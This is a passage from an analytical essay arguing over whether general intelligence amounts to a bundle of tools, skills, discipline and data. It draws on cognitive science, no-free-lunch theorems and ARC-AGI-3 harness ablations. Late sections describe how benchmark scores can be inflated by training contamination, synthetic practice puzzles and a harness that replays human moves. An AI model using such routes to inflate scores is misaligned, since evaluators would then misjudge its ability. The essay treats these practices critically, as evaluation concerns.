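Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, think every measure of general intelligence depends on the researcher's choices. Like Legg and Hutter, they judge general intelligence by the range of goals and environments in which an agent succeeds. There are a great many of both, and an agent may succeed with some and fail with others. To give it a single score, a researcher must sort tasks into types and decide how much each type counts. Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that no fact about the world settles these decisions, and that equally plausible choices produce very different scores.

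Chilson and Schwitzgebel reject both a single scale of intelligence and a sharp boundary between narrow and general intelligence. Like Goldfeder and colleagues, they also object to using human abilities as the standard. They cite the psychologist Howard Gardner's view that different human abilities correlate poorly. This is the weakest part of their case, because people's scores on tests of different abilities do correlate. But their main argument doesn't depend on this claim, since a correlation among people need not hold among machines or octopuses.

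The best reply is that many comparisons come out the same under any reasonable weighting. Suppose Ann succeeds at 90% of repairs and 30% of negotiations, while Ben succeeds at 50% and 60%. Ann scores higher than Ben only if repairs get more than about 43% of the weight. But Carl, who succeeds at 40% of repairs and 20% of negotiations, comes last whatever the weights are. Astral Codex Ten makes a similar point about strength. The boxer Mike Tyson is stronger than the writer's grandmother by any ordinary test, although there may be no answer to whether he is stronger than Arnold Schwarzenegger.

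Deep Blue would outrank any person on a measure that gave chess nearly all the weight, but the definition of general intelligence excludes such a measure because it would not capture success across a wide range of goals. Chilson and Schwitzgebel concede that chess machines are narrower than people by almost any plausible measure.

For closer cases, a researcher can choose weights to suit a stated purpose. Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, applies the philosopher Rudolf Carnap's view that a definition meant to make a vague word precise should be judged by whether it is satisfactory, not whether it is correct. Zoologists, for example, found it more useful to stop counting whales as fish. Similarly, a space agency choosing a crew can sensibly give more weight to diagnosing faults than to writing poetry, though another employer could reasonably rank the same people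 differently. Chilson and Schwitzgebel are therefore right about close comparisons, such as the one between GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, which have different strengths, but they have not shown that generality itself is arbitrary.

### What the fourth premise can claim

The fourth premise of the argument is that "general intelligence" names the right combination of tools, skills, discipline and data. The term here means an ability to reach a wide range of goals. If it meant g, the premise would be false, because g is a pattern of differences in a group. A combination qualifies only if it covers a wide enough range of goals, so anyone who asserts the premise should say which goals and situations count and how well the agent must do in them. People may draw the line in different places but can still agree that a beaver falls below it and a spacecraft engineer above it.

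The theories of Thomson, Kovacs and Conway, and van der Maas show that this ability need not come from one source. That removes an objection to the premise but does not prove it, because some of the parts they describe are not tools, skills or discipline. Tredoux quotes a list by Thomson that includes inherited genes as well as acquired information and practised skills. Working memory is central to process overlap theory, and the training experiments provide little reason to count it as a skill.

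A defender of the bundle claim could revise it to say that general intelligence consists of tools, skills, discipline and enough memory and attention to use them. The revised claim is more plausible, but it means that tools, skills and discipline are not sufficient on their own. Even with pen and paper, a person has to keep enough in mind to decide what to write down.

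## Whether a set of specialised tools can be general

A heart surgeon has scalpels, a heart-lung machine, years of practice, the discipline to count every swab, and scans of the patient's chest. This is the right combination of tools, skills, discipline and data for repairing a heart. But a robot with only this combination could not set a broken leg or book a train, so few people would call it generally intelligent. The surgeon could do both or learn to. If general intelligence is a combination of this kind, hers must be much larger than the one she uses at work.

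The claim that general intelligence is a set of specialised tools is incomplete until its defenders explain what makes a set general. A general set might contain more tools, a way to choose among them, or a way to make new ones.

### More tools

AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019) summarises the economist Robin Hanson's view that the key to intelligence is having many tools, none of them fully general. He argues that most of the value of tools comes from specific ones, and he sees no reason to expect mental tools to be different. Organisms and industrial economies improve through a great many small changes, although academic fields often look for a few simple principles. He gives the example of insects, whose intelligence he thinks lies largely in doing many small things reliably in complicated surroundings. He thought nobody in 2019 could have built a machine that did them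 all.

Hanson says he could change his mind if there were evidence that single innovations had greatly improved a system's performance, particularly evidence of important structural differences between human brains and those of other primates. General-purpose AI models fit his view less well than the AI systems of 2019 did. Engineers did not build a separate tool for each thing these models do, but training may have created thousands of small ones inside the network. If so, Hanson could still be right about what the finished system contains.

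An agent can do a lot with a modest number of tools if it can combine them. An agent that has 50 tools and uses five in a row, with repeats allowed, can choose from 50^5 = 312.5 million sequences. Trying them all, at one minute each, would take almost 600 years. A larger set of tools is therefore more general only if the agent can find a promising sequence quickly.

### Choosing a tool

A patient's chest pain might come from a blocked artery, a cracked rib or a panic attack, and each requires a different treatment. A doctor who can give all three still has to decide which one fits. She might use a diagnostic checklist, but the checklist is also a tool, and something has to determine that it suits this case. If another tool does that, something has to select that tool too. Unless this series goes on forever, something other than a tool must eventually make the choice.

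This argument is an objection to the third premise, that an agent with all the necessary tools, skills, discipline and data needs nothing further. The philosopher Gilbert Ryle used a similar regress in *The Concept of Mind* (1949) against the idea that acting intelligently always means consulting a rule first. People can consult rules well or badly, so by that reasoning they would need further rules for consulting them well. Ryle concluded that knowing how to do something is not just knowing rules about it. A defender of the bundle can similarly reply that the series ends in a skill, which a practised doctor uses without first choosing to use it.

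Computer science has a simpler way to stop the regress, which is to have one procedure that always runs first. Nothing has to choose that procedure, just as a hospital where the triage nurse sees every patient doesn't have to decide who sees her. In *The Algorithm Selection Problem*, Rice (1975) set out the general form of the selection task, in which a selector measures some features of a problem and uses them to pick the algorithm it predicts will perform best.

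For example, many programs can work out whether a logical formula can be made true by setting each of its variables to true or false. In one part of a 2014 competition, the best of 35 such programs solved 77% of 300 problems. Picking the best program for each problem would have solved 92%. To build a selector, which tries to make that choice, researchers run all the programs on a large set of old formulas and record how long each one takes. When a new formula arrives, the selector measures features such as its length and number of variables, predicts each program's running time, and starts the one it predicts will be fastest.

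A selector is itself an algorithm, so researchers can also build a selector that chooses among selectors. In *Towards Meta-Algorithm Selection*, Tornede, Wever and Hüllermeier (2020) compare this to hiring a general contractor, who then picks the craftsmen to build a house. They tested seven selection methods on a scale where 0 means a perfect choice every time and 1 means always using the algorithm that is best on average. A selector of selectors scored 0.04 on one collection of problems, at least as good as all seven ordinary selectors, but 0.51 on another, worse than five of them. In general, methods that were good at choosing algorithms struggled to choose selectors.

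In a larger study, *Algorithm Selection on a Meta Level*, Tornede, Gehring and colleagues (2021) found that learning which selector to use for each problem did not improve the choice of algorithm, but combining the outputs of several selectors did. One reason the first method did not help is that it cannot choose an algorithm that none of the selectors recommends. If two selectors both recommend algorithm A when B would be faster, choosing either selector still gives A.

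The regress caused no problem in these experiments, because a single level of selection brought most of the benefit and no second selector was needed to choose the first. But engineers had given the selector a fixed list of algorithms, chosen what it measured, and supplied past results on similar problems. Some AI models need less of this help. Goldfeder and colleagues point out that these models contain their own selector, which sends each query to a specialised subset of the model's parameters. Training adjusts the selector and these subsets together, so engineers don't have to list the features that matter, although the model still depends on what its training data covered.

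No selector can choose the right algorithm in every case. *Algorithm Selection for Search*, a survey, reports a 2003 proof by Guo that algorithm selection is undecidable in general. A perfect selector might have to know whether each algorithm would ever finish, which is the halting problem. But people don't choose perfectly either, so the proof doesn't show that they can do something a set of tools can't.

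### Fodor on relevance

A doctor may have to make a good decision when nobody has told her which features of the case matter. The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that specialised mechanisms alone could not explain how people do this. In *The Modularity of Mind* (1983), he described a module as a mental mechanism that handles one kind of task and can use only its own information. Vision seems to work partly this way. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two equal lines with different arrowheads look unequal even to someone who has just measured them, because her visual system can't use the measurement.

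His argument against explaining the whole mind in this way has four premises.

1. A module can use only the information available inside it.
2. When a person decides what to believe or do, anything she already believes might turn out to be relevant.
3. For any set of closed modules, there will therefore be cases where the module at work can't reach a relevant belief.
4. People often do bring beliefs from distant subjects to bear on a problem.

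He concluded that the mind must contain something besides closed modules. One of his examples was that botany might bear on astronomy. This happened in 2012, when researchers in Japan found a jump in radioactive carbon in the rings of old cedar trees and took it as evidence that a burst of radiation from space had reached the Earth in the years 774 to 775.

In *The Mind Doesn't Work That Way* (2000), Fodor added a version of the selection argument. Some psychologists believe that people have a module for catching cheats in social exchanges. Before the module can work, something has to recognise that a situation is a social exchange. Whatever does this must also look at many other kinds of situation, so it is less specialised than the module.

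The second premise is that anything *might* be relevant, not that people check everything they believe. People often miss what matters, as many of Gick and Holyoak's students did with the tumour problem until they got a hint. A mind that only sometimes finds the relevant belief might rely on fairly crude shortcuts.

Fodor also doubted that anyone had begun to explain how a computer could judge relevance so broadly. Language models make this doubt less persuasive, since they are computer programs that can connect distant subjects. They don't support the case for closed modules, though, because they can use information from anywhere in the text they are given.

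The claim that general intelligence is a set of tools, skills and discipline can be compatible with Fodor's argument, because the tools can draw on outside information. A doctor using a checklist, for example, can stop at any point and remember something she read about mushrooms. The argument rules out a set of specialised tools that share no information, such as a separate chess program, route planner and translator.

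### Tooby and Cosmides on possibilities

By contrast, John Tooby and Leda Cosmides, two founders of evolutionary psychology, argued in *The Psychological Foundations of Culture* (1992) that the danger was too little specialisation.

1. The number of possible courses of action multiplies with every step an agent plans.
2. A mechanism without any specialised content has no grounds for ignoring any of them.
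3. No creature has time to consider more than a tiny share.
4. Such a mechanism would therefore be swamped by possibilities and would rarely act well.
5. People and animals often do act well.

They concluded that minds contain a great deal of specialised content, and arithmetic supports this. An agent with ten options at each of ten steps has ten billion possible plans. If it knows enough about the subject to rule out all but two options at each step, 1,024 plans remain.

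Tooby and Cosmides also argued that what counts as success varies from one part of life to another, so a rule for choosing good food is no help in choosing a partner. They added that some important facts are almost impossible to learn in one lifetime. For example, a person could hardly discover by trial and error that children of close relatives are more likely to have inherited diseases, but natural selection can produce an aversion to incest over many generations.

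They inferred from this that the mind consists largely of many specialised mechanisms. The philosopher Richard Samuels objected in 1998 that specialised knowledge would do just as well. One general mechanism could avoid being swamped if it could consult a library of facts and methods about food, partners and so on. The library need not be inborn. An experienced surgeon ignores most of the things she could do during an operation, and she can't have been born knowing which ones to ignore.

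Fodor disagreed with Tooby and Cosmides about how the mind is built, but their better arguments are compatible. Fodor's argument shows that an agent must be able to use what it knows about one field on problems in others, and Tooby and Cosmides' shows that it must know a lot about particular things. An agent would meet both requirements if it had a large store of specialised methods and facts and could apply any of them to any problem.

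### No free lunch

In 1997 David Wolpert and William Macready proved that every search method performs equally well when averaged over all possible problems of a certain type. People often cite this result against general intelligence. Wolpert had proved similar results about learning from data, and the results became known as the no-free-lunch theorems.

A small example shows why they are true. A forecaster sees three days of weather, each wet or dry, and must predict the fourth. There are 2^4 = 16 possible four-day histories. For any first three days, the fourth is wet in one history and dry in another, so every rule of prediction is right in exactly eight of the 16. Now suppose the weather changes at most once in four days, which leaves eight histories.

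| Rule | Correct out of all 16 histories | Correct out of the 8 with at most one change |
|---|---|---|
| Predict the same weather as the day before | 8 | 6 |
| Predict the opposite | 8 | 2 |

The first rule is better only because the weather tends to stay the same. The theorems prove that no learner can outperform the others without some assumption about the world. Chollet thinks this is why people's inborn assumptions are the source of their ability to generalise, not a limit on it.

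The theorems are compatible with one agent doing well on the wide range of problems that actually occur. They average over all possible problems, including an enormous number that have no pattern and that nobody needs to solve. An agent needs to do well only in the environments it is likely to meet. *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence* calls the theorems uninteresting because an agent needs to do well only in most environments. This isn't quite right, because no agent can do better than blind guessing in most logically possible environments.

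Goldfeder and colleagues use the theorems to argue that nobody can achieve a general intelligence that covers everything computable. They restate the point in terms of energy, saying that a system that spreads a finite amount over infinitely many tasks has almost none for each. This is a different argument, and it fails when tasks share a method, as all long divisions do.

They accept that learning related tasks together can help with each, but point out that unrelated tasks can compete for a neural network's capacity and make it worse at both. They therefore doubt that an AI that both predicted protein structures and folded laundry would match a specialist at predicting protein structures. They are probably right in many such cases. But general intelligence requires an agent to reach a wide range of goals, not to be the best at each.

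### Making new tools

Before 1953, surgeons could not stop a heart for more than a few minutes, so most repairs inside it were impossible. John Gibbon had to spend about two decades developing a machine that could do the work of the heart and lungs, because choosing more carefully among the existing instruments would not have helped.

Chollet's definition of intelligence concerns this ability to go beyond what one already has. His measure of how efficiently a system acquires skills has four parts:

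- **Scope** is the range of tasks over which somebody is measuring the system.
- **Priors** are what the system knows about those tasks before it starts to learn, whether evolution or a programmer supplied it.
- **Experience** is the information it receives while learning.
- **Generalisation difficulty** is how far the task goes beyond that experience, and so how much the system must work out for itself.

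Leaving out some weights, each task that a system learns to a given standard adds this amount to its score:

generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

Suppose two systems reach the same standard on a task with a difficulty of 0.6. Both start with priors of 0.1, but one needs experience of 0.2 and the other 1.1. Dividing difficulty by the sum of priors and experience gives the faster learner a score of 0.6 ÷ 0.3 = 2 and the slower one 0.6 ÷ 1.2 = 0.5. Installing the finished skill lowers the score because it increases the priors and leaves the system with less to work out. This is why Chollet denies that a stock of skills, however large, is intelligence. The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity "in the foothills of the singularity"* reports that Yann LeCun holds a similar view, that intelligence appears when somebody solves a new problem without prior training.

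A person can learn less efficiently than someone else and still have more general intelligence. A retired engineer who now learns slowly may solve more unfamiliar problems than a bright student, because she has more methods to combine. Chollet's definition counts the student as more intelligent, even though the engineer reaches a wider range of goals, but he doesn't claim it is the only valid definition. The definition measures how well a system learns, whatever mechanism does the learning, so it excludes a fixed stock of skills but not a set of tools that includes methods for acquiring more skills.

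The forum essay *Is General Intelligence “Compact”?* describes two possibilities. General intelligence may be "compact", a single efficient method that works on all sorts of real problems and contains no narrower methods. Or it may be an ensemble, which selects narrow methods, creates new ones when necessary and combines their results. Getting better at prediction in one field should help in many others if intelligence is compact, whereas an agent with an ensemble mostly has to learn each field separately. The research on transfer fits the ensemble better.

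The essay, which is tentative, also uses evidence about face recognition. At six months, babies distinguish monkey faces about as well as human ones, but by nine months they are better with human faces. The resulting ability is evidently narrower than a general method for telling faces apart. But in people born blind, the part of the brain that normally handles vision takes on other work, such as reading Braille. Brains may therefore produce narrow abilities by a fairly general process of learning.

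### A threshold or a growing collection

Thane Ruthenis argues in *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment* that a mind either has general intelligence or lacks it. He thinks a generally intelligent mind can form a concept of almost anything and immediately use it in its plans, while other minds need practice or rewards before they can use a new concept.

He imagines a person who has lost all memory of noughts and crosses. Somebody tells her the rules and says that in an hour she will play against a machine that moves at random. She would begin by looking at the rules, not by imagining random games, and would soon see that the centre is a good square. The centre is on four of the eight winning lines, a corner is on three and any other square is on two.

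The example shows that people can derive a strategy from a description, but this ability doesn't require general intelligence. Since 2005 researchers have held competitions for programs that receive the rules of an unfamiliar game in a formal language and then play it. Counting lines is also a method one person could teach another, so it is a tool.

Ruthenis compares his threshold to the one for computers, which can run any program once they have a few basic operations and enough memory. A commenter on his post replies that very simple systems already cross that threshold and that there are no further ones, so later progress comes from finding better programs to run. On this view, people pulled ahead of other animals because language and culture let them accumulate concepts and methods. The results on social learning in children and apes support this to some extent, though they don't show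 that children's and apes' brains are equally capable.

Kaarel, who writes about AI alignment, also rejects a sharp boundary. In *general intelligence is not that definite*, he sums up thinking as finding "good components for thinking" and using them. The components include words, theorems, scientific methods and habits such as asking what a problem resembles. He doesn't think the ability to find new components marks such a boundary, because people find them by the same sort of thinking they use for everything else. A mathematician, for example, invents a concept by reasoning with the concepts she already has.

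This supports the bundle claim, since it removes the need for a separate faculty that makes the tools. But Kaarel also holds that the ways of finding and using good components are endless, so nobody could write out the complete bundle. He admits that his account doesn't easily explain why people who are good at one thing tend to be good at others.

### Separate services or one system

Even in a complete set, the tools may have to work together closely. Eric Drexler, an engineer, argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that they need not form a single agent. He imagined many AI services, each with a limited job such as translating a text or designing a circuit. Some would develop new services when clients needed them. Together they could do anything a single generally intelligent machine could, although none would pursue wide-ranging goals of its own.

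In this view, a set of specialised tools can be general because making tools is one of the services. But somebody has to notice a problem and ask for the right service. If people do this after the problem arises, they are part of the solver and supply some of its generality.

Poor communication between specialists may also cancel the benefit of combining them. *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence* illustrates this with invented scores for social, spatial and scientific ability, which it multiplies to get an agent's power. A social specialist with scores of 100, 5 and 5 has a power of 2,500, as does a spatial specialist with 5, 100 and 5. If they could combine perfectly, they would score 100, 100 and 5, for a power of 50,000. If they communicated so badly that together they scored only 21, 21 and 5, their power would be 2,205, less than either had alone.

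Yudkowsky (2002), in *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, describes a much tighter combination. He thinks intelligence consists of many subsystems that depend on one another, and that many of them are specialised for jobs inside the mind instead of tasks in the world. He compares them to the heart, which supplies the oxygen an animal needs to stay alive and is not specialised for a task such as chasing prey. Similarly, one part of the mind might form concepts and another might produce mental images, but neither would solve any practical problem alone.

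If Yudkowsky is right, the bundle claim is wrong about the kind of parts that make up intelligence, since a person can acquire a tool separately and use it for a class of problems. But some injuries remove one ability and leave most others intact, which suggests that not all parts of the mind are as interdependent as he thinks. The success of language models also counts against part of his account. He blamed the failures of AI on the search for a single simple principle and expected designers to need the right set of subsystems. Developers have since obtained very broad abilities by training large networks with fairly uniform structures, although specialised parts may form inside them during training.

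### The dispute over the word "general"

LeCun's claim that general intelligence does not exist is partly about how well people perform. "Chess. We suck," he said in the 2025 podcast, because people lack the memory and speed to search through enough moves. Goldfeder and colleagues, who include LeCun, add that even Magnus Carlsen, widely considered the greatest player in history, is good at chess only by human standards. Hassabis replied to LeCun, according to The Decoder, that it was amazing that people could invent chess, science and the Boeing 747 with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering. He conceded that any finite system has to specialise to some degree in what it is learning.

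Both are right, because people play chess badly compared with machines but can learn or invent a very wide variety of activities. Chollet gives better evidence of people's limits. People asked to find the shortest round trip through a few points on a map come close to the best answer, but when asked for the longest, they do worse than a simple rule that always goes to the farthest remaining point. The two tasks look almost the same, but only the first resembles anything our ancestors had to do.

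Goldfeder and colleagues propose "Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence" in place of artificial general intelligence. A system with this intelligence could learn to outperform people at anything people can do, and could also learn useful tasks that people can't do. They would measure the intelligence by how quickly the system learned. This is close to Chollet's definition, except that they reject the word "general" and his use of human intelligence as the benchmark.

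A system that met their definition would reach a very wide range of goals in unfamiliar situations, so it would have general intelligence in the ordinary, limited sense. To that extent the dispute is about a word. They reply that words matter when they name a field's goal, because researchers who think people are general may settle for imitating people. That is a reasonable concern about research strategy, but not a reason to doubt that the ability exists.

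They advise building the best specialists and, where necessary, engineering the coordination between them. So far, both specialised and general systems have worked. AlphaFold is a specialist, while the models with the highest scores in mathematics and software engineering can also do many other kinds of work.

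## How the claim could be tested

Suppose ten teams try to repair a fault in a simulated spacecraft, and three succeed. An investigator finds that all three included a physicist, rechecked their calculations and used a certain handbook, so she concludes that the problem requires physics, checking and the handbook. If a fourth team had succeeded without the handbook, she would have left it off her list. If a team with everything on the list had failed, she would have added "insight". No result could have proved her wrong, because she counts whatever the successful teams seem to share as a requirement.

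She can avoid this circularity by writing the list before the trial. She also has to name the class of problems in advance and choose a way to check for each component that doesn't rely on a team's results on those problems. For instance, she might count a team as skilled at reading circuit diagrams if it can read those of unrelated machines. She can't infer the skill from a successful repair because, as Roitblat stressed, success doesn't show how a team achieved it. She also needs a set of unrelated tasks to measure how broad each solver's abilities are.

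Once she has fixed all this, each part of the argument could turn out to be false:

- The claim that only general intelligence solves these problems fails if a solver chosen beforehand repairs the faults reliably, within the stated limits, but does badly at most of the unrelated tasks.
- The claim that tools, skills, discipline and data leave nothing out fails if teams that have everything on the list still can't repair the faults.
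- The claim that there is no other route fails if teams that lack something on the list repair the faults reliably.

She should also say beforehand what "reliably" means, perhaps eight faults in ten, since any team can be lucky or careless once.

### Sixteen conditions

Nobody seems to have run an experiment that varies all four components together, so the following design is hypothetical and its figures are invented. Researchers recruit engineering graduates, put them in teams and give each team a series of faults in the simulated spacecraft. The teams differ in whether they get the diagnostic software and handbooks, whether they have practised on the simulator for three months, whether they must check every step with a colleague before going on, and whether they see all the readings from the spacecraft's sensors or only a summary.

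Each component can be present or absent, which makes 2^4 = 16 conditions. The researchers assign teams to them at random so that the ablest people don't all end up in the same one. Suppose that teams with all four components repair 80% of the faults. Three of the possible patterns for the other teams are:

| Components present | Number of conditions | Success if all four are necessary | Success if they add up | Success if each missing one halves it |
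|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | near 0% | 0% | 5% |
| One | 4 | near 0% | 20% | 10% |
| Two | 6 | near 0% | 40% | 20% |
| Three | 4 | near 0% | 60% | 40% |
| Four | 1 | 80% | 80% | 80% |

If all four components are necessary, the handbooks add 80 points for a team that has the other three and nothing for any other team. If the components' effects merely add up, the handbooks add 20 points for every team. A study that reported only the average over all the conditions would make the handbooks look less important when they are indispensable (10 points) than when a team can do without them (20 points).

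In the halving pattern, no component is indispensable, but each helps more when the others are present. The handbooks add 40 points for a team that already has the other three components and only 5 for a team that has none. This pattern would refute the premise that an agent without the full combination has no other way to solve the problem. The weaker claim that nobody does well without the full combination would survive if 40% is too low to count as doing well.

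A real experiment might produce a mixture of these patterns. For example, if the summary of the sensor readings is consistent with several faults, no agent could tell them apart from the summary, however skilled it was, just as nobody can solve the twelve-coin puzzle in two weighings. Success would then be near zero in all eight conditions without the full readings, while it might rise gradually across the other eight.

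A gradual rise can also hide strict requirements. Suppose each fault cannot be repaired without three of the four components, and each component is unnecessary for a quarter of the faults. Teams that lack one component can then repair only the quarter that doesn't need it, so their success rate falls from 80% to 20%. That looks like partial success, even though no fault can be repaired without all three components it needs. Researchers need to record which faults each team repaired, not just how many, to detect this.

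The same records help explain why teams with everything on the list still fail. The teams are probably making slips if they fail at different faults, but the list may have left something out if they all fail at the same ones.

The experiment would be large, because researchers need about 60 attempts without a single success to be reasonably sure that a success rate is below 5%. Showing this in 15 conditions would take about 900 attempts. Researchers also can't fully remove a component from a person. A graduate who has never practiced on the simulator still has years of other practice, and a careful graduate will check her work even if nobody tells her to.

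### Taking parts out of an AI agent

Researchers can remove a component from an AI agent more cleanly, because much of what the agent relies on is in its harness, the software that supplies its tools, memory and instructions. In an experiment called an ablation, they remove one component and measure how much worse the agent performs. Several recent ablations use ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of small puzzle games.

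*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), from the ARC Prize Foundation, describes games in which the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and gets no instructions, so it has to work out both the aim and the rules. To score each level, the foundation divides the number of actions a good human player took by the number the AI took, and squares the result. An AI that takes twice as many actions as the person scores 25%, and one that takes ten times as many scores 1%.

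*Schema* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a harness in which the model writes a program that predicts the effect of each action. The harness tests the program against everything the model has seen so far, uses the program to search for a plan, and stops the plan as soon as a prediction is wrong. On the 25 public games, four model configurations scored 1.2% to 20.2% with no tools, 45.4% to 62.3% with ordinary coding tools, and 86.1% to 99.2% with the Schema harness.

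They then removed one part of Schema at a time and ran Claude Opus 4.8 on the ten games that took people the most actions:

| Version of the harness | Score |
|---|---|
| Complete | 72.9% |
| Notes in prose instead of a program | 58.8% |
| No testing of the program against past observations | 62.3% |
| No search for a plan | 59.2% |
| No stopping when a prediction fails | 52.4% |

The agent kept at least 70% of its score whichever part was removed, so no single part was indispensable. The score fell most when the agent lost a check that served as a form of discipline. In one game, the agent without this check assumed that it could refuel more than once at the same station. It continued its plan for 42 actions after a prediction had failed, returned to an empty station and ran out of energy.

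These results look more like the pattern in which components add up than the one in which all are necessary, but they cover only five of the sixteen conditions. Zeng and colleagues report no version with two or more parts removed, so we can't tell whether the losses would add up or performance would collapse. The score also combines success with speed. Without the search for a plan, the agent still solved one level but took 233 actions instead of 65, and so lost most of the points. Every version used the same model and the same skills, so the experiment tested only some tools and some forms of checking, not the whole bundle.

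The form of the input may also matter, as it did for the students who found percentages harder than counts. In *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition*, Banwait (2026) gave Gemini 3.1 Pro the first level of one game in several forms. When the model received the grid as 4,096 numbers, it used up 200 to 300 actions without finishing. It finished in 12 to 24 actions with a picture of the grid, and in 6 when it also had a description of the objects and could write code. A person needed about 10. This was a single trial on one level, so it is weak evidence. The foundation had earlier concluded that the format was not holding models back, because a model with a suitable harness could play well from the numbers alone.

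### One model under two harnesses

In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3's non-public games with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the Standard harness is the same for every company's models, and that the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models, which keep the model's private reasoning from one request to the next and condense the conversation when it grows long.

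The two headline scores also come from different settings for how much the model reasons. When both harnesses use the same setting, the gap is usually even larger:

| Reasoning setting | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra therefore did far better with no extra reasoning and a good memory than with the most reasoning and only its notes. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported a similar effect for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The usual harness discarded Sol's reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest moves once the record grew too long. With changes like those in the Provider Adapter, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI was reporting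 on its own product, but the foundation's figures for Astra are consistent with its account.

Astra's two scores came from the same model, so the gap between them does not show progress over time. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although Sol's figure came from the Standard harness. The fair comparison is between Astra's 62.7% on that harness and Sol's 7.8%. The Provider Adapter both keeps the reasoning and condenses the conversation, so the gap between Astra's scores also does not show which change mattered more. A proper ablation would switch on one at a time.

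The memory provided by the harness made a large difference to both models, but the results also depended on the model itself. Sol had much the same kind of memory in OpenAI's test and scored only 38.3%, on public games that the foundation describes as easier than the hidden ones.

Astra could write notes even under the Standard harness, but this tool did not fully substitute for remembering its own reasoning. That supports the revised version of the bundle claim, which adds memory and attention to tools, skills and discipline.

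In another test, Astra could write and run its own code. For a maze game with guards, it wrote a program to find routes, then another for fighting and a third to predict where the guards would patrol. This is much like what we would expect from a bundle of tools and skills that can make new tools. But ARC Prize treats such results as the joint performance of the model and its tools, because the people who set the human baseline had no computer or paper.

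### Specialists and generalists at the olympiad

Testing whether some problems are solved only by agents with general intelligence requires comparing a specialist with a generalist on the same problem. An ablation makes a different comparison, between an agent and a reduced version of itself. The International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils, comes close to providing the comparison needed.

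In 2024 Google DeepMind tested two specialised systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad problems. They solved four problems and scored 28 points, the level of a silver medal, according to Maginative. AlphaGeometry 2 solved the geometry problem in 19 seconds. AlphaProof solved the other three, including one that only five human contestants solved, as Scientific American reports. But people first had to translate the problems by hand into a formal language, and Google DeepMind (2024) says the systems took up to three days on some of them, while human contestants have two sessions of four and a half hours.

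A year later, Google DeepMind (2025) reported that a version of its language model Gemini had solved five of the six new problems and scored 35 points, enough for a gold medal. It read the official problems and wrote its proofs in ordinary language, within the pupils' time limit. An OpenAI model solved the same five problems and got the same score.

The specialists' results count against the claim that problems of this kind need general intelligence, although not decisively. Anyone who helps after a problem arrives counts as part of the solver, so the solver in 2024 included the generally intelligent people who translated the problems into formal language. Their contribution was probably small, since translating a problem is much easier than solving it. Using a narrow program for the translation would remove this objection.

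The results from the two years are not a fair comparison of specialists and generalists, because the problems were different, the systems were a year apart, and they may have used very different amounts of computing power. It is also uncertain how general the later systems were. Willison (2025), in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*, calls Google's system a custom research model, so its developers may have prepared it for this sort of mathematics. A fair test would give a specialist and a generalist the same unpublished problems, with equal time and computing power. It would then give both some unrelated tasks, to check that the specialist is narrow.

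### New problems each time

A system can also do well on a test because its developers planned for similar problems or its training data included them. The ARC benchmarks are designed to prevent this. They are based on Chollet's definition of intelligence as efficiency in learning new skills, so they are meant to give every solver problems it hasn't practised. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes the aim as "easy for humans, hard for AI".

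ARC-AGI-1, from 2019, is a set of coloured-grid puzzles. The solver sees a few examples of a grid before and after a change, works out the rule, and applies it to a new grid. Every puzzle has its own rule, so remembering old answers doesn't help. ARC-AGI-2, from March 2025, kept the format but combined several rules in each puzzle. People spend about 30 seconds on a puzzle in the first version and about five minutes on one in the second.

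Progress on the first version was slow. In 2020 the winner of a public competition solved about 20% of the hidden puzzles by searching through combinations of hand-written operations, which is a narrow method. By 2024 the best competition score was still only 53.5%. Models that reason at length before answering came next, and the foundation dates the main advances on the first two versions to the year between late 2024 and late 2025. Progress on ARC-AGI-3 was faster still. The best commercial model scored 0.5% at its release in March 2026, and six months later Astra scored 62.7% under the Standard harness.

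The ARC Prize Foundation says people can solve every game in ARC-AGI-3, but it tested each game on ten people and kept those that at least two of them finished. OpenAI estimates that the average tester would have scored 48% on the public games. On 96% of levels, Astra under the Provider Adapter needed fewer actions than the typical person who finished the level. If these games require general intelligence, either Astra has a good deal of it or the games require less of it than their designers thought. The foundation says it is not claiming that Astra is generally intelligent, because the games, unlike most of life, have fixed rules and definite goals.

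Models may also have solved each version faster because developers had more chance to prepare. The foundation found a sign of this when it tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think on the older puzzles. The prompt contained only grids of numbers and mentioned neither ARC nor colours, but the model's reasoning included "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)", the colours ARC assigns to those numbers. Its training data evidently included a lot of ARC material. That doesn't prove the data included the hidden puzzles, since the public ones use the same colours.

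A company can still prepare a model for hidden puzzles by having it invent millions of similar ones, solve them, check the solutions automatically and train on those that worked. Each hidden puzzle is then new, but it resembles many that the model has practised. The foundation believes that something like this has happened with the first two versions, whether or not anyone intended it. It therefore made the hidden games in ARC-AGI-3 unlike the public ones. It also treated two games as too similar if one program could play both and was less than half as long as two separate programs.

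People can also put a solution into the harness. To demonstrate this, the foundation published a harness that replays human moves and scores 100% on the public games. It also asked researchers to build harnesses more honestly, looking at only three of the games. One of these raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, but on another game the model scored 0% with and without it. A tool designed for particular games may not help with others, so Schema's 99.2% on the public games needs to be confirmed on hidden ones.

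Training a model only on old text can also prevent leaks, but for most purposes it is more practical to write new problems after the solver is complete.

### Rating what a problem demands

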